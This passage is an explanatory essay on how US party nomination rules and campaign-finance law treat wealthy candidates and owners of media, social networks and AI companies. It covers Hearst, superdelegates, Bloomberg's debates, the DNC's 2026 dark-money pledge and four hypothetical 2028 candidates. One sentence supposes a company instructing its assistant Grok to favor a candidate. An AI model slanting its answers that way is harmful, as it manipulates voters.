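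Most AI owners would find it harder than Piñera did to sell their media channels. Chilevisión was a separate business with a willing buyer, and so is the *Washington Post*, but X and Grok are now parts of SpaceX, and an assistant such as ChatGPT is both a media channel and the source of its company's value. If Musk took office and sold X, he would still own an AI developer the government regulates and a rocket company it depends on. The Czech experience suggests that putting these companies in a trust would not be enough, because he would know what was in it.

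Musk has come closest to founding a business-firm party. On July 5, 2025, a month after he fell out with Trump, he announced the America Party on X, citing a poll of his followers in which about 65 percent backed the idea. He had the money and the media channel but no candidates or places on state ballots, and by late August the *Wall Street Journal* was reporting that he had put the plan aside.

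## How party nomination rules and campaign law let owners in or keep them out

Even if it had been on every state ballot, Musk's America Party would probably have struggled, because American third parties rarely win. Ross Perot, a computer-services billionaire, spent more than $60 million of his own money on the 1992 presidential race and won 19 percent of the vote but no states. A rich outsider who wants to be president has a better chance running for the nomination of one of the two main parties, as Donald Trump did. Party leaders could once block such a person on their own. Now primary voters mostly decide the nomination, and party officials control little more than the debates.

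### William Randolph Hearst and the convention of 1904

Hearst owned newspapers in five cities when he sought the Democratic nomination for president in 1904, a year after he entered Congress. His papers promoted him, and he paid organizers to set up political clubs around the country.

When the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 1904, almost no state held a presidential primary. State conventions, which local party leaders usually controlled, chose about 1,000 national delegates, and a candidate needed two thirds of their votes. Anyone who held together more than a third of the delegates could therefore block a nomination. In New York, Hearst's home state, the leaders preferred Alton Parker, a judge, and the state's 78 delegates had to vote for him as a bloc. On the first ballot, Parker won 658 votes and Hearst about 200. Parker was nine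 votes short of two thirds, and other delegations then switched to him.

The leaders who stopped Hearst had motives besides protecting democracy from a media owner. Conservatives in the party feared him because he wanted an eight-hour working day and the breakup of monopolies. Parker, who won the nomination, had a wealthy banker, August Belmont, as one of his main backers. He lost the election to Theodore Roosevelt by almost 19 points.

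Party leaders could also let an owner in when it suited them. In 1905 Hearst's papers printed a cartoon of Charles Murphy, who ran New York City's Democratic organization, in prison stripes. A year later Murphy needed a strong candidate for governor and backed Hearst. Voters rejected Hearst by about 58,000 votes but elected the other Democrats running statewide.

### How primaries took over

Conventions kept this power for six more decades. Many states adopted primaries, but most delegates did not have to follow the results. In 1968 Hubert Humphrey won the Democratic nomination without competing in a single primary, while police beat protesters outside the convention in Chicago. After he lost to Richard Nixon, a commission led by Senator George McGovern, and later by Representative Donald Fraser, reviewed the party's rules.

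The McGovern-Fraser commission told state parties to choose delegates through open, well-publicized procedures in the year of the election. It did not require primaries, but many states found that a primary was the simplest way to comply. The share of Democratic delegates chosen in primaries rose from about two fifths in 1968 to nearly three quarters in 1976. Many of the new state laws covered Republicans too.

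Party leaders still had informal influence. In *The Party Decides* (2008), Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller found that politicians' endorsements before anyone voted predicted the nominee well. From 1984, Democrats also gave a share of convention votes to members of Congress, governors and party officials, known as superdelegates, who could support any candidate.

In 2016 most superdelegates backed Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders. She also won more delegates in the primaries, but his supporters objected that party officials had tilted the race. In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee (DNC) barred superdelegates from voting on the first ballot unless a candidate has already won enough delegates in primaries and caucuses to secure the nomination.

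The rule change made it easier for an outsider to win the Democratic nomination in 2020. Primaries and caucuses awarded 3,979 delegates, and there were about 770 superdelegates. Under the old rule, a candidate needed a majority of the combined total, about 2,375 votes, so one opposed by every superdelegate would have had to win about 60 percent of the other delegates. Under the new rule, a candidate could win on the first ballot with 1,991 votes, just over 50 percent of the delegates awarded by primaries and caucuses. Superdelegates could still vote on a second ballot if nobody won the first.

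Republicans had even less protection in 2016. The party officials among their delegates generally had to vote for whoever had won their state, and some states gave the winner every delegate. Trump won South Carolina's primary with 32.5 percent of the vote and received all 50 delegates. He did not win a majority in any state until New York in April. By the end he had about 45 percent of the primary vote and 58 percent of the delegates. His opponents at the convention wanted to free delegates to vote as they pleased, but fewer than a quarter of the rules committee supported sending the proposal to the floor.

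Money did not decide the 2016 Republican presidential primary. A super PAC supporting Jeb Bush raised more than $100 million, and Bush won four delegates. By the end of February 2016, Trump had spent about $10 million on advertising but had received news coverage worth an estimated $1.9 billion, according to mediaQuant figures published in the *New York Times*. He did not own a news outlet, but networks covered him because people watched. Leslie Moonves, then head of CBS, said of the campaign, "It may not be good for America, but it's damn good for CBS."

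### The case for gatekeepers and the reply

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that parties ought to keep would-be authoritarians off the ballot. Most people vote for their party's nominee whoever it is, as about nine in ten Republicans did in 2016. Anyone who wins a major party's nomination therefore has a real chance of becoming president, and a dangerous candidate is easiest to stop at the nomination stage. Politicians who have worked with a candidate may also know things about him that voters don't.

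Levitsky and Ziblatt suggest four warning signs: a politician rejects democratic rules, denies that opponents are legitimate, tolerates violence, or is willing to restrict civil liberties. Their American examples include Henry Ford, the carmaker, whose newspaper spread antisemitic conspiracy theories. A magazine's 1923 reader poll put Ford ahead of President Warren Harding, but he had little support among the politicians who controlled nominations, and he did not run.

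*How Democracies Die* attributes the decline of party gatekeeping to outside money, which grew after *Citizens United*, and to cable news and social media, which let a candidate become famous without a party's help. An owner with an AI fortune and a social network has both the money and the media reach.

Critics reply that gatekeeping denies voters a choice. The old conventions were overwhelmingly white and male, and Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that the leaders who ran them often ignored ordinary members. Leaders also block candidates for reasons unrelated to democracy, as Hearst's opponents did, and Sanders's supporters suspected the superdelegates of doing the same.

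Another objection is that party insiders may be easier for a billionaire to win over than voters are. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of a financial data company, spent more than $100 million helping Democrats win House seats in 2018. When he ran for president a year later, several of the members he had helped endorsed him. Insiders can protect a party from a rich outsider only if they do not depend on his money, and many Republicans in Congress now depend on Musk's. But insiders are a better safeguard than voters against a candidate whose main strength is a feed or network that reaches millions of voters but has little effect on people who know him.

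### Michael Bloomberg and the donor threshold

Bloomberg entered the Democratic race on November 24, 2019, and refused all donations. Refusing donations kept him off the debate stage, because the Democratic National Committee required candidates to have both support in polls and a minimum number of individual donors. For the debate of January 14, 2020, the minimum was 225,000 donors.

On January 31, three days before the Iowa caucuses, the DNC dropped the donor requirement for the February 19 debate in Las Vegas. A candidate could qualify by polling at 10 percent in four national polls or 12 percent in two polls of Nevada or South Carolina, or by winning a delegate in Iowa or New Hampshire. Bloomberg, who was advertising heavily across the country, qualified the day before the debate.

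The DNC said that donor numbers had been a good measure of support before voting began, but that votes and polls were better afterwards. An adviser to Sanders accused it of changing the rules for a man who was trying to buy the nomination. In December, the committee had refused a request from several candidates, led by Senator Cory Booker, to relax its polling requirement. Bloomberg had given the DNC more than $300,000 shortly before he entered the race. Nobody has shown that the gift influenced the decision, and the committee had a plausible reason for the change, but it changed the rule while the old one was keeping a billionaire out of the debates.

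Debating hurt Bloomberg. Elizabeth Warren attacked him over his alleged remarks about women and over agreements that stopped former employees from talking about their complaints. Morning Consult polling found that his net favorability among Democratic primary voters fell 20 points after the debate. He withdrew on March 4, the day after 14 states voted, having won only American Samoa and about 50 delegates. He had spent about $1 billion, or about $400 for each of his roughly 2.5 million votes.

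The donor requirement might not have kept out a billionaire who was willing to ask for donations. Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, used his own money to advertise for small contributions, met the requirement and debated in October 2019. He spent more than $250 million and won no delegates. Anyone worried about rich candidates could conclude from these two campaigns that letting them debate is safer than excluding them and leaving their advertising unanswered.

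### The Democratic pledge of November 2026

On November 23, 2026, the DNC announced 12 debates for its 2028 presidential primary, starting in June 2027. To take part, candidates must sign a Fair Campaign Practices Pledge and denounce certain advertising by outside groups. The committee acknowledges in its *2028 Democratic Primary Process* (2026) that it has no legal power to ban super PACs or dark money groups. It can only decide who appears in its debates.

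*DNC Ties 2028 Debate Stage to a Pledge Against Dark Money* (Moore, 2026) reports that in 2022 and 2023 the DNC refused to let its resolutions committee vote on a resolution against dark money in party primaries. Ken Martin, the DNC's chair, won support for such a resolution in August 2025.

Candidates must denounce spending that meets three conditions:

- The money comes from a super PAC or from a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the usual kind of dark money group.
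- It promotes the candidate or opposes one of the candidate's rivals for the nomination.
- It pays for television, radio, digital, billboard or mail advertising.

Complaints work as follows:

1. A campaign that has signed the pledge reports an advertisement to the DNC through a representative it has named. Voters, reporters and watchdog groups can't file complaints.
2. The DNC decides whether the advertisement meets the conditions. It will post complaints, decisions and denunciations on a public tracker.
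3. If the advertisement supports a candidate, that candidate must complete a standard statement denouncing the spending. If it attacks a candidate, all of that candidate's Democratic opponents must do so.
4. A candidate who misses the deadline cannot debate until he or she complies. A report that arrives too late for one debate counts toward the next.

Suppose seven candidates are running and a super PAC attacks one of them. The other six must all denounce it, whether or not the group supports them, so the DNC does not have to work out whom the attack was meant to help. But if every candidate regularly denounces groups, voters may not learn much from the statements.

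The penalty also does not grow with the spending. A candidate has to denounce each organization only once, so a super PAC that has spent $1 million and been denounced can spend another $50 million with no further penalty for its candidate under the pledge. Schneid (2026) points out in *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* that the groups can keep advertising.

The pledge does not cover the general election or ads that only attack Republicans. Moore notes that it also leaves out House and Senate primaries, where AI super PACs spent heavily in 2026. Candidates do not have to respond when labor unions, trade associations, limited liability companies or ordinary corporations buy ads, or when a super PAC sends text messages, makes automated calls or knocks on doors. An AI company could avoid the pledge by buying ads for a candidate itself instead of giving to a super PAC,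 though it could no longer use a bland committee name to distance itself from the advertisements.

As the DNC describes it, the pledge does not limit candidates' spending of their own money. It also does not cover how a social network ranks posts or how an AI assistant answers questions, because neither is an advertisement and the companies that run them are not super PACs or nonprofits.

Advisers to more than half a dozen possible candidates disliked the plan, and some called it "half-baked" and "without real teeth" (Political Wire, *2028 Teams Are Not Pleased by the DNC's Super PAC Rule*, 2026). Martin called it an "imperfect step forward" (Quarshie, *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem*, 2026). The plan's supporters include Sanders and Warren on the left and more moderate Democrats such as Representative Jason Crow, and the party advertised this range (DNC, *WTAS*, 2026).

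Otterbein (2026), in *DNC limits 2028 primary candidates' ties to big-money groups*, asks whether the limits will be more than symbolic. Most of the likely candidates had expected super PACs to help them. Democrats have dropped their objections to such groups before. Barack Obama's team promoted one in 2012, and Joe Biden's campaign ended its opposition in 2019, shortly before his supporters set one up. The pledge would at least make such a reversal harder during a primary, because a candidate can't easily encourage donors to support a group after signing a statement against it.

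The threat of missing a debate works best on candidates who need the exposure. In 2023 the Republican National Committee required debaters to promise to support the party's eventual nominee. Trump refused, skipped every debate and won the nomination. A candidate who has a large audience, or whose friend owns a social network, could make the same choice.

### The governors' objection

Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, told Politico in an interview published on December 5 that he did not expect many governors to sign the pledge unless the DNC changed it. He also said "active negotiations" were under way, according to Political Wire's *Beshear Calls for Changing DNC Campaign Finance Pledge* (2026). The Democratic Governors Association said the rules favored Washington insiders. A DNC official acknowledged the complaints to Politico but said the rules were final.

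The dispute is about money that candidates raised before the presidential race. Federal law lets senators and House members move money from their existing campaign accounts into a presidential campaign, but governors can't transfer what they raised under state law. In 2019 Sanders moved about $12.7 million this way and Warren about $10.4 million, according to *When the Rules Meet Reality* by the lawyer George Hornedo (2026). Booker had about $23 million in his account in mid-November 2026, and Senator Mark Kelly had more than $26 million at the end of September.

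Governors already had this disadvantage before the pledge, as Hornedo notes, but the pledge blocks one way of making up for it. It bars candidates from signing a joint fundraising agreement with a party committee until they are the presumptive nominee. Under such an agreement, a donor writes one check, and the candidate and the party divide it by a formula. Beshear suggested letting each candidate make an agreement with one state party. A donor who had already given a candidate the $3,500 maximum for the primary could then give the state party up to $10,000 a year through the same appeal.

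If 2,300 donors each gave $10,000, they would match Booker's $23 million, but the money would belong to the state party. The party can give a candidate only $5,000 per election, and under the pledge it may not let the candidate choose its primary advertising. Hornedo thinks a candidate would benefit mainly from fundraising advertisements that feature him, whose cost the party would share. Beshear's proposal would therefore help a governor less than one would expect from the sums.

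The DNC has this ban because state and local parties help run delegate selection. If one of them raised money with a candidate, the other candidates could reasonably doubt that it would treat them fairly.

The governors' complaint applies to some governors more than others. J.B. Pritzker of Illinois, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, spent more than $300 million of his own money on his first two campaigns. He could also fund a presidential race himself, without transferring anything from a state account.

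### Which money the law limits

The limits below applied in the 2025–26 election cycle, and those on gifts to candidates and national parties rise with inflation.

| Who gives | To whom | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | A federal candidate | $3,500 per election |
| An individual | A state party's federal account | $10,000 a year |
| An individual | A national party's general account | $44,300 a year |
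| An individual or a corporation | A super PAC | None |
| A candidate | His or her own campaign | None |

*Buckley* struck down limits on self-funding, and the Supreme Court has since removed rules meant to offset the advantages of self-funded candidates. Congress had let House candidates collect larger donations if an opponent spent more than $350,000 of his own money. In *Davis v. FEC* (2008), the Court ruled that this penalized the self-funder for using his right to speak. In 2022 it struck down a $250,000 cap on the post-election donations a campaign could use to repay its candidate's loans. A rich candidate can therefore lend his campaign more than that and ask donors to repay it all after he wins, though each donor must still stay within the ordinary limit.

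The political scientist Jennifer Steen found that congressional candidates who relied on their own money did worse than those who raised similar sums from donors. One reason may be that asking people for money also recruits supporters.

On June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its nominees. The limits had ranged from $65,300 for most House races to about $32.4 million for a presidential race, according to Ballotpedia. J.D. Vance and other Republicans brought the case in 2022, when he was running for the Senate.

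Defenders of the limits argued that without them, a donor could evade the $3,500 cap by giving a large sum to the party, which would then spend it as the candidate wished. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the majority disagreed because other rules already count a gift to a party as a gift to the candidate if the donor directs it to that candidate, and because parties and candidates must disclose their donors. The Court also repeated that Congress may limit campaign money only to prevent corruption, meaning the exchange of money for official acts, and not to keep donors from having too much influence.

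The ruling could strengthen party leaders against outsiders. A party can now pay for as much of its nominee's advertising as it can afford, which gives a nominee without a fortune more reason to stay on good terms with party officials, while a self-funded nominee needs them less. The change matters mainly after the nomination, because the limits applied to general elections. In a primary, party spending on advertising coordinated with a candidate usually counts as an ordinary contribution, which the law still caps.

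Super PACs are still barred from coordinating with candidates. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, expect them to remain popular because they can accept unlimited sums, while national parties can't take corporate money. An AI company that wants to spend $50 million on an election would still have to use a super PAC or a nonprofit, or buy advertisements itself.

The Constitution allows only a "natural born Citizen" to become president, and the Twelfth Amendment applies the same test to the vice president. This excludes Musk, who became an American citizen in 2002, as well as Sergey Brin, who was born in Moscow, and Jensen Huang, who was born in Taiwan. It does not exclude Bezos, Zuckerberg, Page or either Ellison. Musk could still run for the Senate or become a cabinet secretary. In 2003 Senator Orrin Hatch proposed an amendment that would have made people eligible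 for the presidency after 20 years as citizens, but it was never adopted. Musk has now been a citizen for that long.

### News outlets that belong to a candidate

Campaign law lets a media owner use his outlet much more freely to support another candidate than to support his own candidacy. The press exemption is narrower for an outlet that a party, a political committee or a candidate owns or controls, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *News story, commentary, or editorial by the media*. It covers only genuine news reports, and only if the outlet's campaign reporting gives "reasonably equal coverage to all opposing candidates". The FEC made the same distinction between news and editorials when it advised a candidate in 1976.

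The press exemption in federal campaign law covers CBS editorials that praise a friendly senator. If David Ellison, who controls CBS, ran for president himself, the exemption would no longer cover editorials in his favor, and CBS might be making an illegal corporate contribution to his campaign by airing them.

The exception has mattered in two presidential campaigns. Steve Forbes kept writing columns in his family's magazine while he ran in 1996. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, sued him in 1998, arguing that the columns were an illegal contribution, but later dropped the case. In 2019 the editor of Bloomberg News told his staff not to investigate Michael Bloomberg or any of his Democratic rivals during the primary, but to continue investigating Trump. Treating the Democrats alike probably helped the company legally, but it meant telling readers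 less about a presidential candidate.

A broadcaster that lets one candidate use its airtime must also offer the same opportunity to the others, except in news programs, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Equal opportunities* (2010). In February 2026 Stephen Colbert said CBS's lawyers had told him not to broadcast an interview with James Talarico, then seeking the Democratic nomination for the Senate in Texas. CBS said it had only warned that the interview might entitle Talarico's rivals to airtime. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where the rule does not apply.

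### Whether platforms count as press

The FEC has not decided whether a social network is part of the press, and it has avoided the question in the best-known cases.

In October 2020 Twitter, which Musk did not yet own, stopped users from posting links to *New York Post* articles about Hunter Biden, the son of Democratic candidate Joe Biden. Republicans complained that this was an illegal gift to the Biden campaign. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) rejected the complaints in 2021. Its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021) accepted Twitter's claim that it had enforced its policies on hacked material for commercial reasons, not to influence the election. In a related case, all six commissioners agreed to clear Twitter but split three to three over the proposed explanation of that decision, according to the FEC's *MUR #7832*.

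Two Republican commissioners, Dickerson and Trainor, wanted to go further. In *Supplemental Statement of Reasons*, they argued that Twitter was probably a press entity, because about 15 percent of American adults regularly got news there and choosing which stories to distribute is what editors do. They also doubted that the commission could investigate a feed, because it would have to examine mostly automated decisions about billions of posts and would either miss a great deal or intrude heavily on the company. They thought Congress should decide how to regulate platforms, since the people who wrote the law had checks and 30-second television ads in mind.

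The commercial explanation would be harder to accept if Musk boosted a candidate he had publicly endorsed. The commission considered a similar case after Musk interviewed Trump live on X on August 12, 2024. They talked for more than two hours before an audience of about a million, and Musk urged people to vote for Trump. The campaign-finance group End Citizens United complained that X had paid for a campaign event.

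The law treats the cost of a message as a contribution to a candidate if someone other than the candidate pays for it, the candidate is involved, and the rules cover that kind of content. According to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, the interview appeared to meet the first two conditions. It did not meet the third, because the rules cover internet messages only if someone pays to place them on another person's website, and X had used its own site. The commissioners dismissed the complaint 4–0 in April 2025, as the FEC's *MUR #8301* records.

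The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2025) relied on this internet exemption and did not decide whether X is a press entity. If Musk's company had paid a television network to air the same conversation as an advertisement, it would probably have made an illegal contribution. *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy* (Owens and McCoy, 2024) traces the exemption to the early 2000s, when the commission wanted to protect personal blogs. The exemption now also protects X, which has hundreds of millions of users.

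Owners of traditional news outlets have won similar cases. Common Dreams reported that the FEC voted 4–0 to dismiss a complaint by Trump's campaign that the *Washington Post* had illegally helped Harris by paying for social media promotion of articles critical of him.

The livestream decision does not clearly cover a hidden change to a feed. The rules also count goods or services as a contribution if a company provides them for less than its usual price. X sells extra reach to advertisers. If it gave a candidate the same reach for free, with the candidate's knowledge, a regulator could count that as a contribution worth what advertisers would have paid. X could reply that it ranks everyone's posts without charge and that no rule requires it to rank them neutrally. Nobody appears to have tested either argument.

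The law is also unclear about AI assistants. Grok's answers on X's own site are internet messages that nobody paid to place, so the exemption would seem to protect them even if the company had instructed Grok to favor a candidate and had agreed on that instruction with the candidate.

### Four invented candidates

Suppose four Democrats, all born in the United States, run for president in 2028 under these rules:

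- Ames founded a software company and spends $300 million of her own money.
- Brandt is a senator with $20 million in her Senate account. Five donors have given $100 million to a super PAC that supports her.
- Cole is a House member with little money. His friend owns a social network, interviews him live and has the feed show his posts an extra two billion times. At an assumed advertising price of $5 per thousand views, that would cost $10 million.
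- Diaz is a governor with $15 million in a state account that he can't use.

| Candidate | Contribution limits | Debate pledge | Ban on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Do not apply to her own money | Nothing to denounce | Irrelevant, because her own campaign does the spending |
| Brandt | Apply to her campaign, but not to the super PAC | Must denounce the super PAC once | May not plan advertisements with the super PAC |
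| Cole | Apply to his campaign, but probably not to his friend's help | Nothing to denounce | Probably does not stop the live interview; untested for the feed |
| Diaz | Apply to nearly all the money he can raise | Can't raise money jointly with his state party | Irrelevant, because he has no outside group |

Diaz is the most constrained. To match Brandt's starting $20 million, which took Brandt's super PAC only five donors, he needs at least 5,715 people to give him the maximum of $3,500. To match Ames, he needs about 85,700 such donors.

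If Brandt's super PAC attacks Diaz on television, Diaz's campaign can report it. Ames, Brandt and Cole must then all denounce the group, although Ames and Cole have nothing to do with it. Once they have, all four can debate and the attacks can continue. Diaz can't make a similar complaint about Cole's interview or extra views, because neither is advertising by a super PAC or a nonprofit. He may not find out about the extra views, which no campaign has to report if the exemptions apply.

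Ames would have a problem only if the DNC again required a minimum number of donors and she refused to ask for money. The DNC plans to announce the polling and fundraising requirements for the early debates in January 2027. If she asked for one-dollar contributions, as Steyer did, she could probably qualify. If she bought the social network herself, she would lose the press exemption for commentary because she would be a candidate who owned a media channel, but the internet exemption might still protect what she published on her own site.

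A candidate who can spend freely may still lose the nomination. Suppose Ames wins 35 percent of the vote in every state, Brandt 25, Cole 22 and Diaz 18. Democrats divide delegates in proportion to the votes among candidates who reach 15 percent, so with the 2020 numbers Ames would have about 1,390 delegates, far short of the 1,991 needed to win on the first ballot. Superdelegates could vote on the second ballot, and Brandt and Diaz might have the advantage because they are more likely to know them personally. If each state instead gave all its delegates to the leading candidate, as South Carolina's Republicans did in 2016, Ames would win every delegate with the same 35 percent.
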